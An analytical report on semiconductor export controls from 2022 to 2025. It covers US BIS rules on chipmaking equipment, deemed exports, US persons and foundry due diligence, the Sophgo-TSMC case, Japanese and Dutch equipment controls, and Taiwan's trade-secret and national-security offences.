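The other half of this control targeted Chinese toolmakers. If they could build their own etchers and scanners, the restrictions on foreign machines would lose their effect. The 2022 rule therefore required a licence for anything covered by the EAR that would be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, even equipment for old chips.

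This disrupted American and allied companies that had parts made in China. One company, a supplier of equipment for growing silicon crystals, wrote that its engineers had stopped all work and that its survival depended on a licence. BIS dealt with the first problems by issuing private letters of authorisation. In 2023 it limited the control to goods on its main control list, which exempted ordinary screws and tubing, and gave American and allied companies until the end of 2025 to move production of less sensitive parts or get individual licences. Chinese toolmakers received no grace period. BIS also refused to limit the control to equipment for advanced chips, because many machines can be used for both advanced and older chips.

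Whether the two controls require a licence for a part depends on who is buying it and what for. A supplier needs a licence to sell an American vacuum valve on the control list to a Chinese toolmaker that will build it into a new etcher. The supplier doesn't need a licence under either control to sell the same valve to a Chinese fab that makes only older chips, as a spare for an etcher the fab already owns, but it does need one if the fab makes advanced chips.

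An American company also needs a licence to sell a listed part to a factory in a third country if it knows that the part will end up in equipment production in China. In April 2024 BIS began to treat direct and indirect exports of this kind differently, as described in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Update Commerce Releases Multitiered Updates to Semiconductor and Supercomputer Rules* (2024).

Several companies warned that foreign customers would "design out" American parts to avoid the controls, and BIS changed its licensing policy in response. Since 2023 it has presumed approval for a sale if a foreign product not subject to the EAR does the same job, because a refusal would only send the order to a competitor.

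### Technology and deemed exports

The EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. It can be a drawing, a table of settings, a conversation or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. Most of the know-how behind an etch recipe fits this definition. But the EAR do not cover published information, and the control list generally covers only information specifically responsible for a product reaching the controlled level of performance. An engineer can therefore freely take a general understanding of how plasmas behave to another country.

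For each listed machine, BIS also lists the technology for developing and producing it. The list classifies the technology for making chips by the type of chip. Information for making an AI chip above the performance limits needs a licence for China, but information for making an ordinary phone chip on the same production line may not be listed. The end-use control covers much of this unlisted information, because it applies to information as well as goods. An American company therefore needs a licence to email any process settings to an advanced Chinese fab. In September 2024 BIS also listed the technology for making chips with the newest transistors, whatever the chips are for. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds stacked sheets of silicon.

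A foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a package of software and design rules that helps them design chips the foundry can make. BIS leaves most of these kits out of the main technology entry. A kit specifies which shapes will work on a process but doesn't include instructions for running it.

Telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export even if nobody leaves the country. If a toolmaker in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese employee, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. Similarly, a Dutch company that shares controlled American technology with a Chinese employee in the Netherlands may be making a deemed re-export.

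The new controls on chipmaking do not apply to deemed exports. BIS excluded them in 2022 and kept the exclusion in December 2024. A toolmaker can therefore teach a Chinese engineer in California how to build one of the newly listed deposition machines without a licence. The toolmaker would still need a licence to share technology that BIS controlled before 2022, such as the technology for building EUV scanners.

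BIS was evidently unsure about this. In October 2023 it asked companies what would happen if it ended the exclusion, how they protected their technology, and how much American leadership depended on foreign employees. It also asked what guidance foundries needed when they received chip designs, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). BIS acted on the foundry question fifteen months later but left the exclusion in place.

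American toolmakers hire many of their engineers from abroad, so they could lose people they cannot easily replace if the exclusion ends. While it remains, some of those engineers will learn controlled technology and later go home. BIS warned in 2023 that anyone who acquires such technology in the United States and then passes it to Chinese nationals may need a licence, but it is hard to detect when someone passes it on in conversation.

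### The US persons rule

BIS can also restrict what Americans do with entirely foreign goods. Under the 2022 rule, US persons need a licence to ship such goods to an advanced fab in China, service them there or help arrange the shipments. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised in the United States, and anyone physically in the country.

If a Japanese machine with no American content breaks down in a Chinese fab that makes 14 nm chips, BIS has authority over an American engineer who flies in to repair it, but not over the machine itself. A Japanese colleague could do the same work without breaking US law.

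Congress gave BIS this power over people only for a few purposes, mainly nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. BIS therefore had to connect chip factories to weapons. It argued that advanced chips can be used to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles, and that China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, so an American engineer cannot know where the chips will end up. The first point is true of powerful chips generally. The second depends on a broader reading of the law, because it treats uncertainty about a chip's use as grounds for restricting work at a fab that may mostly supply phone makers. One commenter noted that no allied government had told its citizens that helping an advanced Chinese fab could by itself count as supporting weapons of mass destruction.

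This part of the rule covers only shipping, servicing and "facilitating", which BIS defined as making a shipment easier by helping to bring it about. BIS confirmed this limit when a commenter asked whether the rule covered any job or contract that might benefit advanced chipmaking in China. Lawyers, clerks and IT staff can carry on with routine work, but a manager who approves the shipment needs a licence. If the job involves no servicing and no controlled technology from the United States, an American who works at a Chinese fab and improves its yield on machines already installed might therefore be outside the rule, though relying on that reading would be legally risky.

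BIS expected five licence applications a year under the main part of the US persons rule, compared with 1,600 for advanced computing chips and related items. Most of those affected stopped working instead of applying for a licence.

The rule took effect on October 12, 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported that day that KLA and Lam Research had withdrawn staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading NAND chipmaker, and had paused installing new machines. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rule meant. Naura, one of China's largest toolmakers, told its American staff in China to stop developing equipment. The Journal also counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

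The departures hurt most at fabs that relied on American machines. ASML could send engineers of other nationalities, but Lam and KLA are US persons themselves, so the restrictions applied to them whichever engineers they sent. Toolmakers' engineers also help to install and tune new machines, so YMTC was left with expensive equipment and fewer people who knew how to run it well.

Some companies paused work that the rule did not restrict, and BIS later expressed regret about this. BIS gave foreign chipmakers with fabs in China one-year authorisations, which allowed companies such as the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix to keep their Chinese plants running. When a commenter doubted that the US government could track machines once they were in China, BIS pointed out that toolmakers usually have staff on site. The rule had sent those same staff home, so the withdrawals worked against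 this part of the policy.

In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in closely allied countries. It also allowed Americans to service listed foreign machines at Chinese facilities that make only older chips. The rule now mainly restricts Americans employed by Chinese companies, who can avoid it by changing jobs or giving up their citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, was an American citizen in 2022, but AMEC's annual report for 2024 gave his nationality as Chinese.

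### One chip in a foreign machine

In 2024 Chinese fabs were still buying machines made outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that many of these machines relied on American technology, if only because they contained chips that foundries had made with American tools. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule to cover them.

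The first covers certain advanced machines going to any buyer in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The second covers a much wider range of equipment, including machines for ordinary chips, but only if a specially marked company on the Entity List is involved in the sale. BIS added 140 organisations to the list at the same time. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS marked nine of the new entries and seven existing ones for these extra restrictions.

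Imagine a toolmaker with its head office and factory in Singapore that designs and builds an ordinary plasma etcher without American technology or parts. It sells the machine for $5 million to one of the specially marked Chinese companies. The machine's control board includes a $3 chip from a foundry in Taiwan.

The *de minimis* test does not cover the machine, because the chip is Taiwanese and the American content is zero. But the chip meets the new rule's test if the foundry made it using an etcher, an inspection machine or any other major piece of equipment that is a direct product of specified American technology. The Singaporean machine then meets the test too, because it contains that chip. Since the toolmaker knows who the buyer is, the machine falls under the EAR, and shipping it from Singapore to China requires a licence from BIS.

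The toolmaker may not know which machines the foundry used, but BIS concluded from supply-chain data that companies can presume any chip was made with at least one American tool. It therefore told exporters to treat the presence of a single chip as a warning sign that the rule applies. For this purpose, chip production includes packaging and testing, so a foundry would have to avoid American testers as well as American etchers to keep its chips outside the rule.

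If the Singaporean company sold the same etcher to a Chinese fab that lacked the special marking, the second rule would not apply, and the first rule would apply only if the etcher was one of the listed advanced types. A toolmaker based in Japan or the Netherlands could generally make either sale without a US licence, because BIS exempted those countries and others with their own controls.

This goes considerably further than the Huawei rules of 2020, because it claims authority over both the chip and another company's product that contains it. Nearly every modern machine contains a chip, so in principle the same reasoning could apply to almost any machine. BIS limited the claim to chipmaking equipment and to particular buyers and destinations, but those limits are policy choices that BIS could widen.

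It also makes US law harder for foreign companies to avoid. A toolmaker could once replace American valves and pumps with Japanese ones until the American content of its tools fell below the 25% threshold. Now it would also have to find chips made on a production line with no relevant American equipment, and Chinese companies have the strongest reason to build such a line.

### Sophgo and the foundry rule

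In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die (the bare piece of silicon) made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. TSMC notified the US government. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-equipment company Bitmain, and it stopped shipments to Sophgo that month. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

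CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies. That would be enough for a million of Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, which combines two of them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated the number of dies at closer to three million. Both are outside estimates, but even the lower one makes this a far bigger failure than the smuggling of finished chips in suitcases.

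TSMC could lawfully make chips for Sophgo, which was not on the Entity List at the time. The Huawei rules applied only if TSMC knew, or had reason to know, that Huawei was involved. A separate limit on powerful AI chips applied to all of China, but a foundry cannot always judge a chip's performance from the layout it receives, and a packaging company may later join several dies. TSMC told investors in 2025 that its position in the supply chain limited how much it could learn about the final use of its chips. That is a fair description of most orders, but TSMC should have asked more questions when a little-known Chinese customer ordered a large AI die that closely resembled a Huawei design.

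In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain AI chips at 7 nm and below. In January 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. BIS (2025) said the rule responded to public requests for clearer procedures and was intended to help foundries and packaging companies comply.

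The rule reverses the starting assumption. When a foundry receives an order for a logic chip at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. As first issued, the rule gave companies three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved, or one that qualifies as authorised because of where it is based and what it has submitted to BIS.
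- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS confirms the same count.

The limit separates most phone chips from most AI chips. Apple's A17 Pro, a phone processor from 2023, has 19 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors use, the rule set the limit to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, because ordinary chips will keep gaining transistors.

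Under this rule, TSMC could not have relied on Sophgo's statement about its own business alone. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have qualified as an authorised designer, so TSMC would have needed a transistor count from a packaging company that BIS trusted. A buyer could still use a front company outside China, so BIS also required foundries to collect and report information about designers that BIS had not individually approved. The rule shifts much of the enforcement work from American officials to TSMC and Samsung, which see the orders first.

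Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a US investigation into the Sophgo chips. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a sum of that size is possible. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. By the end of 2025 the department had announced neither a charge nor a settlement.

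## How Japan and the Netherlands set their own controls, 2023 to 2025

The US rules of October 2022 stopped American toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese fabs, but they left Japanese and Dutch companies mostly free to take over the business. A US official quoted by CSIS admitted to Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us."

### The understanding of January 2023

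The United States had consulted its allies before October 2022 but then acted alone. CSIS gives two reasons. Chinese chipmakers were buying machines as fast as they could, and waiting for an agreement would have given them more time. US officials also wanted to show that they would not ask allies to bear costs that American companies were not already bearing.

This was a gamble because it gave Dutch and Japanese companies a reason to develop rivals to established American machines. Previously, a company that did so would have spent billions and won only a small share of the market. With the Americans shut out of China, it could have had Chinese customers to itself and used the profits to compete elsewhere. The United States therefore wanted its allies to promise not to replace the American machines, and to stop exporting advanced lithography machines to China. People who knew the terms told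 CSIS that the agreement included both.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement on chip export controls in late January 2023. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding", because the governments had not settled every detail. None of them published a text, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. Part of the agreement may never become public, since a government can start refusing licences that it used to grant, and it doesn't have to change any published rule to do so. Unlike the members of CoCom, the three countries had no common control list and could not veto each other's exports.

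Each government then announced controls under its own law. Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher wrote to parliament on March 8, and Japanese trade minister Yasutoshi Nishimura published a draft rule on March 31. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* notes that neither announcement named China or mentioned an agreement with the United States. The Japanese rule took effect on July 23 and the Dutch one on September 1, which gave Chinese fabs several months to stock up.

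### Japan's 23 items

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 requires licences for goods and Article 25 for technology. The act leaves the list of controlled items to cabinet orders, which set out broad categories, and to an ordinance from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which gives the technical details. METI could therefore add chipmaking equipment by amending the ordinance, without a new law.

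*半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), by the Japanese export-control association CISTEC, goes through the 23 new items. Eleven are machines for deposition, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspecting EUV masks. The remaining four are for lithography: immersion DUV scanners, protective covers for EUV masks, the machines that make those covers, and coater-developers designed for EUV.

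Japan's list went beyond the American one. According to CISTEC, one of Japan's eleven deposition entries covered at least 95% of the machines the United States had listed in October 2022, and the other ten covered machines not on that list. BIS added etching, cleaning and heat-treatment equipment to its own list three months after Japan's rule took effect.

When a reporter asked whether the rule was aimed at China, Nishimura said that it applied to every destination and that Japan was not falling in line with the American measures. However, exporters can use bulk licences, which cover many shipments, for 42 countries and territories (the other Wassenaar members except Russia, plus Taiwan and Singapore), but need an individual licence for about 160 others, including China. Jiji Press said in the headline of *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) that the ministry had exports to China in mind.

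Leaving China out of the text lowered the risk of retaliation and fitted a system built around Wassenaar, which does not single out countries. It also makes the controls harder to evade, because an export to a Chinese buyer's front company in Malaysia still needs an individual licence. Malaysia is not among the 42 exempt destinations.

Nishimura added that the rule was not an embargo and that METI could approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use. Reuters reported in July 2023 that METI, unlike BIS, would not start from a presumption of refusal.

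### Licences for know-how

Japan controls the know-how for building a listed machine along with the machine itself. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023) explains that an existing clause covered the technology needed to design or manufacture any equipment on that part of the list. METI only had to add the software for operating the new items. A Japanese toolmaker therefore needs a licence to send China the drawings for a listed etcher, just as it does to send the etcher.

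This protected the toolmakers' knowledge but not the recipes that a fab develops on their machines. METI closed part of that gap in September 2024. Its *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) describes a new control on technology for designing or making chips with gate-all-around transistors, the newest type. The ministry states that this technology includes process recipes. A company in Japan that works out the gas flows and pressures for etching such a chip now needs a licence to share them with a Chinese fab.

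The control exempts most process design kits and any information used to qualify or maintain a machine. Toolmakers can therefore keep servicing equipment without a licence under this entry, although a good service engineer also learns what makes a process work. The entry does not cover recipes for the older fin-shaped transistors, which Chinese foundries already make.

METI also listed certain electron microscopes that can photograph a chip's circuits in fine detail, and software that turns the images into a layout. An engineer could use both to copy a competitor's design. Other additions covered quantum computers and chips that work at extremely low temperatures.

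One of the 2024 changes loosened the rules. METI's original entry for immersion DUV scanners had no limit for overlay (alignment accuracy). The new entry covers only scanners with an overlay of 2.4 nm or less, the same outer limit the United States uses. METI said it was adjusting its thresholds to keep a level playing field, so Japanese companies would not need licences for machines their foreign competitors could sell freely.

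The changes in 2025 had less to do with chipmaking machines. METI's *「外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令の一部を改正する政令」が閣議決定されました* (2025) announced controls on cryogenic coolers, metal 3D printers and some silicon and germanium materials. In October METI extended its End User List of foreign organisations that may be involved in developing weapons. The list had covered only weapons of mass destruction but now also covers conventional weapons, and it grew from 748 organisations to 835, according to METI's *大量破壊兵器等の懸念又は通常兵器の開発等、取引状況等の確認を要する外国・地域所在団体の情報を提供する「外国ユーザーリスト」を改正しました* (2025). METI stresses that the list is not an embargo, but an exporter must apply for a licence to supply a listed organisation unless the goods will clearly not be used for weapons.

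### The Dutch regulation

The European Union's common list of dual-use goods that need an export licence is based largely on the Wassenaar Arrangement. A member state can go further under Article 4 of the EU regulation, which covers goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or Article 9, which allows national controls for public security or human rights. CSIS expected the Dutch to use Article 4, and suggested that the United States had stressed the link between chips and nuclear weapons partly to remind them of that option.

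The Dutch government chose Article 9, which required it to notify the European Commission but not to connect each machine to a nuclear or missile programme. Schreinemacher's letter gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership, an aim that is hard to distinguish from industrial policy.

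The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, requires a licence from the minister to export six kinds of equipment from the Netherlands to destinations outside the EU. Three are deposition machines, two relate to the covers for EUV masks, and the sixth is the immersion DUV scanner. The requirement also applies to specially designed parts, software, and the technology needed to develop, produce or use the equipment. ASML therefore needs licences for covered scanners and for many of the spare parts and instructions that keep them running. The ministry expected only 24 applications at first and then 20 a year.

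A formula determines which scanners the regulation covers. It multiplies the light's wavelength by 0.25 and divides the result by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. An immersion scanner with 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35 scores about 36 nm. A dry scanner with the same light and an aperture of 0.93 scores about 52 nm. The limit is 45 nm, so only the immersion scanner is covered. Wassenaar's version of the formula uses 0.35 instead of 0.25, which gives the same immersion scanner a score of 50 nm and leaves it uncontrolled. The Dutch lowered the number to cover immersion scanners like this one, which Russia would never have agreed to control under Wassenaar.

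To be covered, the scanner must also have an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) said this included the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models. The Dutch government can withdraw a licence, including for foreign policy reasons. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the government had done so for some shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

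Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, were not precise enough to fall under the Dutch rule. In October 2023 the United States restricted their sale to some advanced Chinese fabs anyway, citing their American parts. *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters story carried by XM, reports that members of the Dutch parliament raised questions about sovereignty and that ASML struggled with two separate licensing systems.

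The Dutch government resolved this by adopting the American limit. On September 7, 2024, it extended its licence requirement to immersion scanners with an overlay of up to 2.40 nm. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) said the company would now apply to the Dutch government, instead of the American one, for licences to export the two models. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances. Japan's new overlay limit took effect a day later, which suggests that the three governments were still coordinating closely.

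Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added more deposition and cleaning machines to the Dutch controls from April 2025, along with equipment that finds defects of 21 nm or smaller. It also covered software for optimising DUV masks and any upgrade that lets a controlled scanner process at least 1% more wafers an hour. The upgrade control matters because Chinese fabs already own many of these scanners, and speeding one up adds capacity much as a new one would.

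In November 2025 the EU added the most precise immersion scanners to its common list, so every member state now controls them. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) kept the 1.50–2.40 nm group of scanners under Dutch national control.

### How the legal powers compare

Japan and the Netherlands can restrict a type of machine almost as easily as the United States can, but they have much weaker powers over particular buyers, unlisted goods and activities abroad. The table draws on the CSIS comparison and the rules themselves.

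| Power | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product lists | BIS can list an item at once and for chosen countries | METI lists items for all destinations, with easier licensing for 42 | The minister can add to the EU list for all destinations outside the EU |
| Named buyers | Entity List, including Huawei, YMTC and Naura | End User List, limited to weapons concerns | No list; the EU would have to use sanctions |
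| End uses | Unlisted goods for advanced chipmaking in China, as well as for weapons | Unlisted goods for weapons | Unlisted goods for weapons and some military uses |
| Services and people | US persons need a licence to service advanced Chinese fabs, even on foreign machines | Licences for listed technology; other services only if linked to weapons of mass destruction | Licences for listed technology; other services only if linked to weapons of mass destruction |
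| Reach abroad | *De minimis* test and foreign direct product rule | No equivalent | No equivalent |

Export controls are less effective when companies can avoid them by producing abroad. In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal, but it defeated much of the purpose of the controls. A toolmaker would find it harder to move production of one of the 23 items abroad, because it would need a licence to transfer the production technology to its subsidiary.

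### The exemption of December 2024

When BIS extended its rules to foreign chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with suitable controls of their own. It did not exempt South Korea, though CSIS notes that South Korea might qualify if it adopted controls equivalent to the American ones. Companies had to comply from December 31 (Federal Register, 2024).

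The exemption offered allied governments the same trade the Dutch had made over the two older scanners. An ally that adopted its own controls kept the licensing decisions, and its companies dealt with only one government. Refusing would not have protected its toolmakers' sales, because the American rule would have applied to them anyway, so an ally would have gained little by it except being able to blame Washington.

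The United States also gained from its allies' controls. It would struggle to check every circuit board in a foreign machine or inspect a foreign factory, but Dutch customs officers can stop a shipment before it leaves. Allied controls also cover machines with no American content and help the United States avoid another argument about sovereignty.

The Dutch announced their 2025 additions six weeks after the American rule. The timing fits the bargain but does not prove that the exemption was the reason. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025), the new trade minister, Reinette Klever, cited growing security risks from the equipment.

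To get this cooperation, the United States accepted controls narrower than its own. A Japanese toolmaker can generally sell an ordinary etcher that is not among the 23 items to a specially marked Chinese company without a licence from either government.

### The dispute over the remaining gaps

American toolmakers object to this kind of sale. Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce Department official, had explained the problem to a Senate committee in February 2023, before the allied rules existed. He said the understanding would not restrict what Dutch and Japanese citizens did for advanced Chinese fabs, include anything like the Entity List, or stop sales of parts to Chinese toolmakers. Japanese and Dutch companies could therefore still sell goods and services that their American competitors could not.

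For example, an American company needs a licence to supply even an ordinary etcher to a SMIC fab that makes 14 nm chips, and BIS will almost certainly refuse one. A Japanese company can supply an etcher that is not on Japan's control list and send engineers to tune it. SMIC still gets its machine, and the American company loses revenue that would have paid for research. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that such losses could eventually undermine American competitiveness.

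Allied governments say they decide for themselves which sales are dangerous. Schreinemacher called the Dutch policy "country-neutral" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Klever later said the government had tried to minimise disruption to trade, and the ministry stressed that it would judge each application on its merits.

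The allies also face costs that the United States does not cover. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned in March 2023 that his country "won't just swallow this". Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, writes that some Japanese policymakers and business leaders feared Chinese retaliation and the loss of Chinese customers. Park wants the United States to offset some of these costs, which would give allies a better reason to tighten their controls than the threat of American rules.

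Case-by-case licensing can be strict in practice. ASML told Chinese customers not to expect its NXT:2000 series and better immersion scanners from the start of 2024, although the Dutch had not formally banned them. For listed machines, the American and allied rules may lead to similar decisions. The American complaint is much stronger for unlisted machines, parts and engineers, because allied officials receive no application in most of those cases. To require applications, Japan and the Netherlands would have to treat advanced chipmaking itself as a weapons risk, as the United States did in 2022, or give themselves new legal powers.

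## How Taiwan made chip secrets a matter of national security, 2013 to 2025

Taiwan relies mainly on criminal law to stop employees from taking chipmaking recipes to rivals, which is a bigger danger for it than companies exporting the recipes themselves. The Dutch and Japanese controls apply when a company wants to send a machine or a drawing abroad. TSMC does not want to share its newest recipes with competitors, so an export licence would do little to protect them.

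### The earlier losses

Taiwan passed its Trade Secrets Act in 1996 but added criminal penalties only in 2013. The Act, in the Ministry of Economic Affairs' official translation (*Trade Secrets Act*, 2020), protects information that people in the field don't generally know, that has economic value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. An etch recipe on a restricted server would normally qualify. A person who steals, copies or discloses such a secret for unlawful gain, or to harm its owner, faces up to five years in prison, or one to ten years if the aim is to use the secret abroad.

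TSMC's best-known disputes began before these penalties existed. In 2003 it sued SMIC in California, alleging that SMIC had hired more than a hundred of its employees and asked some of them to bring secrets. SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006. A jury found against SMIC in 2009, and SMIC then agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC some of its shares.

Liang Mong-song, a senior research director at TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC sued him in Taiwan, and in August 2015 the Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was mass-producing 14 nm chips. In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, which began making 14 nm chips two years later. Much of this progress may have come from his skill rather than from stolen secrets, which is why such cases are hard to prosecute.

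The first major test of the 2013 penalties was a case about memory chips. UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, had agreed to develop DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company, and hired engineers from the Taiwanese arm of the American chipmaker Micron. Some brought Micron's files with them. In June 2020 a Taiwanese court sentenced three engineers to between four and a half and six and a half years in prison and fined UMC NT$100 million. UMC pleaded guilty in the United States that October and paid $60 million. In January 2022 a Taiwanese appeal court cut the NT$100 million fine to NT$20 million, or about $700,000, and suspended it. US prosecutors had valued the secrets at up to $8.75 billion. An American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

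The one-year minimum sentence gave judges a great deal of room to be lenient. The maximum was a lesser weakness, since the trial court had been able to impose long sentences. Four months after the UMC appeal, Taiwan's parliament sharply raised the minimum for the most important technologies.

### The two new offences

Parliament amended the National Security Act on May 20, 2022. Under Article 3 of the National Security Act, the new offences cover a trade secret only if it belongs to a national core key technology. A leak of the technology to a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force must threaten serious damage to Taiwan's national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. The technology must also meet one of two further conditions:

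- Taiwan needs to control it because of an international convention, national defence or the protection of critical infrastructure.
- It can give Taiwan a leading technology or greatly strengthen an important industry.

The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, must then publish the technology on an official list. The second condition lets the cabinet list a technology for economic reasons alone, and advanced chipmaking clearly meets that condition.

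The article forbids four acts:

- obtaining such a secret by theft, embezzlement, fraud, coercion, unauthorised copying or other improper means, or using or leaking it afterwards
- copying, using or leaking a secret that one already knows or holds, without the owner's authorisation or beyond its limits
- keeping or hiding a secret after its owner has asked for its deletion or destruction
- obtaining, using or leaking a secret while knowing that another person has treated it in one of these ways

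The Trade Secrets Act forbids almost the same acts as the national-security law. They become national-security crimes because of whom the person works for or where the secret is meant to go.

The more serious offence is to act for a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force. It also covers acting for an organisation that one of them set up or effectively controls, or for a person one of them sent. The lesser offence requires intent to use the secret abroad, but no foreign employer or sponsor. The act makes no exception for friendly countries, so an engineer who takes a secret to Japan or the United States can commit either offence.

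A TSMC engineer who photographs a 2 nm etch recipe for a Chinese foundry commits the more serious offence if the Chinese state controls the foundry. If the buyer is a private Japanese toolmaker, prosecutors would probably have to rely on the lesser offence, based on the intention to use the recipe in Japan. If the toolmaker wanted the recipe only for an office in Taiwan, neither offence would apply, but the Trade Secrets Act still would.

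| Offence | Prison | Possible additional fine | Owner's complaint needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act, ordinary theft or misuse | Up to 5 years | NT$1–10 million | Yes |
| Trade Secrets Act, for use abroad | 1–10 years | NT$3–50 million | No |
| National Security Act, core technology for use abroad | 3–10 years | NT$5–50 million | No |
| National Security Act, core technology for a foreign country, China or a hostile force | 5–12 years | NT$5–100 million | No |

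The 2022 amendments tripled the minimum prison term for a person who only intends to use a secret abroad, but did not change the maximum term or fine. Taiwanese courts can suspend only sentences of two years or less, and the new minimum is longer than that, so a convicted engineer will normally go to prison unless the court finds grounds for reducing the term.

The act provides some of those grounds. A court may reduce the sentence of a defendant who confesses during the investigation and at every stage of the trial, and may reduce or waive it for someone who surrenders. If the surrender leads investigators to accomplices or prevents serious harm, the court must waive the penalty.

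The three-year minimum also affects crimes committed overseas. Taiwan can generally prosecute its citizens for an act abroad if the minimum sentence is at least three years and the act is also a crime where it took place. The Trade Secrets Act's one-year minimum is too short to meet this threshold, but Chang notes in *Taiwan's recent developments in trade secret protection* that some of the new penalties do meet it.

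Under the official text, a court can impose the fine only in addition to a prison sentence, although Taipei Times (2023) described it as an alternative. If the offender gained more than the maximum fine, the court can raise the fine to between two and ten times the gain. Soldiers, civil servants and staff of public schools and state enterprises can also lose their pensions.

Attempts are also crimes, so an engineer who tries to download a recipe for a foreign buyer can be prosecuted even if TSMC's security system blocks the transfer. Mao, Yu and Tien (2026), in *Investing In... 2026*, explain that lawmakers included attempts because a completed theft could do extremely serious damage.

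### When the employer is liable

A company also faces a fine if an employee or agent commits one of these crimes in the course of their work, unless the company's representative did everything possible to prevent it. If an engineer steals a recipe to help the company win an order, for example, both could be prosecuted.

Parliament did not specify what a company has to do to meet this standard. Chang finds that prosecutors no longer accept general policies or warnings to staff and look instead for documented measures, such as tiered access to files, training, monitoring, and checks when employees arrive or leave. A foreign supplier that hires from TSMC would therefore be wise to record how it keeps new employees from bringing files with them. Whether judges will be as demanding as prosecutors is still uncertain.

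The top basic fine of NT$100 million was worth about $3.2 million in late 2023, which a large chip company could easily pay. A fine set as a multiple of the gain could be much larger, but a court would first have to determine how much the company earned from the secret. That may be difficult if investigators find the recipe before the company has used it.

### From 22 technologies to 42

The new offences depended on a list of protected technologies, which the government took more than a year and a half to publish. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), Taiwan's science ministry, first had to write the procedure for designating them. Its rules of April 2023 set up a committee of 21 to 27 members from government, research institutes, the security services, the judicial authorities, universities and industry, so the companies that own the technology have some influence over what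 the government protects. The pro-independence Taiwan Statebuilding Party held a press conference to demand that the government bring the amendments into force.

The Executive Yuan published a first list of 22 technologies on December 5, 2023, and the offences took effect soon afterwards. The list covered defence, space, agriculture, information security and chips. Its two main chip entries were manufacturing at 14 nm and below, and advanced packaging, including packages that combine chips with optical components.

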